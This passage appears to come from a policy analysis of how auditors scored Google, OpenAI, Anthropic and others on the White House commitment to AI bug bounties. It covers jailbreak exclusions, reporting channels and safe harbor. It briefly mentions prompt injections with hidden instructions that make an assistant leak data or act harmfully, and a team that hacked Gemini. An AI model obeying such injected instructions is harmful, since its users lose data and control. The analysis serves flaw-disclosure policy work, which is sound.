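With a full mark, Google would draw level with Anthropic, and its average across the eight commitments would rise from 72.2% to 78.4%, just ahead of Anthropic's 77.1%. Wang and colleagues note that others could use their data to produce different scores.

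### The case for two points

The auditors preferred narrow tests, which explains why they broke the commitments into small pieces, but not why a company should need both of these pieces. They could check whether a company did either one as easily as they could check each separately.

A better argument is that a separate program is stronger evidence of a company's effort. A company that adds AI to an old bounty can reuse its staff, payment system and legal terms, and may do little more than edit the list of what the bounty covers. A separate program requires it to write rules for AI and decide how much to pay for each kind of flaw. Google's experience gives this some support, since its employees conceded in 2025 that the scope of the AI rewards had been unclear while those rewards were part of the Abuse VRP.

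But the companies didn't promise a particular amount of effort, and having a separate program is a poor measure of effort. Inflection got the point for a small, closed pilot, while Google didn't get it for a public program that produced more than 150 reports in its first year.

### Security flaws and unsafe behavior

The score is also arguably too generous. The White House named only one weakness, "unsafe behaviors", and Google's bounty left out jailbreaks, the most direct way to make a model behave unsafely.

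Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, made this criticism a year after the promise, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He thought that the bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but left out important safety concerns, including jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. He blamed the vague wording, under which "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". (The article's author disclosed having a partner who works at Google DeepMind.)

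The grammar of the commitment supports him. The words "unsafe behaviors" apply to the option Google didn't take, which covers new bounties, contests and prizes. The option for existing bounties mentions only "AI systems", so Google could have met it by adding a single product.

The purpose of the commitment suggests a broader reading. It is based on the idea that weaknesses may remain after red-teaming, and the first commitment covers red-teaming for biological and chemical risks as well as bias. The weaknesses that red teams miss presumably include dangerous answers, not only leaked data.

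The auditors followed the literal wording. A company that paid $100 for one type of flaw in one AI product could have got the same point as Google, whether or not it ever fixed anything. Where the commitments were vague, Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a "minimum viable standard", even if the company also acted against the commitment. This helps explain why Google lost no marks for excluding jailbreaks, but it makes the auditors' strictness about a separate bounty harder to understand.

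Google's defense is that a bounty is the wrong format for jailbreaks and that people can report them inside each product. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) described trying to do this. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they got no acknowledgement and could not track what Google did with the report. They could also fill in a legal complaint form, which warns that Google may not act on it. Both options let them point to one bad answer, but neither let them explain how a jailbreak works.

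This is fairly strong evidence that the feedback button can't replace a proper reporting channel, though it dates from 2026 and the options may have been different in 2024. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in the subject. Google did much better on ordinary security flaws. It had clear, working channels for reporting them in early 2024, and a test of how companies handle reports might have raised its score.

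Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They point out that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have since worked with Anthropic on a published scale for the severity of jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. A company could use a scale like that to decide which reports deserve payment, which weakens another possible objection, that nobody can say how much a jailbreak matters.

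Google's exclusion is normal for the industry. Even OpenAI, which later opened a bounty for safety problems, excludes jailbreaks from it and pays for them only in occasional private campaigns on topics such as biological risk. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, both require researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which can prevent them from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Google's bounty covers less but is open to anyone.

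Google would probably still have scored 50% if the auditors had written one indicator for security flaws and another for unsafe behavior. That split would be a better reason for the half mark than the lack of a separate program.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic meet the same standard?

OpenAI's full marks are hard to justify from the evidence in the audit. Both points rest on one announcement from April 11, three months before the White House promise. In it, OpenAI (2023) launched a bounty for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", with rewards from $200 to $20,000.

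The auditors gave OpenAI one point for launching the program and the other because it "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". The announcement doesn't support the second reason, because OpenAI was starting a bounty, not expanding one, and didn't mention model issues.

The detailed rules contradict the auditors' reason. TechTarget reported that OpenAI put problems with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they also had a directly verifiable security impact. OpenAI explained that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", which is close to what Google said about jailbreaks in 2025. OpenAI could have changed its rules before the audit's cut-off, but the auditors cite no such change. Stein-Perlman was still criticizing OpenAI in mid-2024 for excluding issues with its models.

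If the auditors had strictly applied their condition that a separate bounty must reward reports of safety issues, OpenAI would have lost that point. Its total would have fallen to 24, the same as Anthropic's and one more than Google's.

Anthropic has a better claim to the point for a separate scheme, because its bounty was for safety issues in its models. But the auditors credited that one program under both indicators, which the criteria don't forbid. So a company can get full marks by starting a small AI bounty and enlarging it, while a company that adds AI to a much larger bounty gets half.

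Microsoft got two points, one for launching an AI bounty and one for a Copilot bounty that follows the terms of its existing programs. Google's AI rules also had their own scope within an existing program, but they earned only one point. Stein-Perlman says Microsoft's bounty excluded jailbreaks too, but it had a separate name and page, which may explain the difference in scores.

### Could anything else have earned the missing point?

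Google's live hacking events look a lot like contests. Roni Carta, one of the three researchers who earned $50,000 from hacking Google's AI, returned to Las Vegas with his team for the 2024 event. Carta (2025) wrote in *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* that they won the "MVH" award, for most valuable hacker. The auditors could not have used his account, since they excluded outside sources and it appeared after their cut-off. But Google had published its own figures for the 2023 event before the cut-off, and the auditors don't discuss them.

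The other candidate is the AI VRP, which Google launched too late for the audit. The table applies the auditors' conditions for a separate scheme to both:

| Condition | Live event on language models, 2023 | AI VRP, from October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a bounty, contest or prize | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards reports of vulnerabilities and safety issues | Vulnerabilities, yes; safety issues, unclear | Vulnerabilities and some abuse risks, but not jailbreaks |
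| Lets outsiders take part | Yes, by invitation | Yes |
| Covers the flagship model or system | Covered Bard, before Gemini 1.0 existed | Yes, the Gemini apps |
| Gives the public enough information | Doubtful | Yes |
| Is not a company-wide program | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 event is a borderline case. The need for an invitation shouldn't count against it, because Anthropic's and Inflection's programs were closed too. The lack of public information might count against it, as it did for Cohere. Google published the number of reports and the total reward, but an outsider couldn't choose to join. The timing is also awkward, because the event came before Gemini 1.0. The 2024 events came after Gemini 1.0, but they weren't only about AI.

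Google also took part in a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. Richardson and Hansen mentioned it in the post that earned Google its point, and wrote that thousands of outside researchers could look for problems there. The contest wouldn't qualify as Google's own, because Google joined it alongside other companies. The auditors had already credited it under external red-teaming.

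The AI VRP meets every condition except possibly the one on safety issues. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, says the program focuses on security vulnerabilities and "specific abuse risks", such as hidden instructions that make an assistant leak data or take harmful actions. The program passes if an assistant that acts against its user counts as a safety issue. It fails if the condition requires payment for jailbreaks, but then OpenAI's 2023 bounty should have failed too.

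With the new program, Google could also have lost the point it already had, because the AI rewards are no longer part of the Abuse VRP. On a strict reading of the criteria, Google would gain the point for a separate bounty but lose the one for including AI in an existing bounty, so it would still score 50% with a clearly better program. Google would probably keep the second point, though, because it added AI categories to its Chrome bounty in 2025. An auditor who used the same criteria today, and was as lenient as Wang and colleagues were with OpenAI, would therefore probably give Google full marks.

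### Legal protection and other assessments

Neither of the audit's two indicators covers legal protection for researchers, probably because the White House text doesn't mention it. But Wang and colleagues wrote that the commitment requires companies to support outside research, and they referred to Microsoft's safe harbor policy when explaining one of its points.

Because Google's security program excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who jailbreaks Gemini may miss out on legal protection as well as a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that trying to get harmful output from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that a safe harbor for security research may not clearly apply to a subject the security program excludes.

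In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre described a more general lack of safe harbor, payment and shared systems for reporting AI flaws. He named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies starting to build such systems. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report form, legal wording that developers could adopt, designs for flaw bounties, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. Google could get full marks from the auditors without doing anything about a central body, even though a jailbreak that works on Gemini may also work on its competitors' models.

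Surveys of the industry suggest that a yes-or-no mark is a crude way to describe a company's policy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI. A study of 264 vendors, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), sorts policies into three groups: those that welcome reports of AI flaws, those that don't mention them, and those that exclude them. Google fits the first and third groups, because it welcomes reports of prompt injections that steal data but excludes jailbreaks.

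The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) puts Google closer to its competitors. Its panel of seven experts gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each a C+ for risk assessment, a section in which bug bounties are one of six indicators. This is only weak evidence about Google's bounty, since the panel graded the section as a whole and most of it concerns tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta is the only company whose bounties the index singles out for praise, for covering catastrophic risks. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave listed Meta alongside Google among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. Both can be right if Meta pays for certain catastrophic risks but not for jailbreaks in general, which Google could also do.
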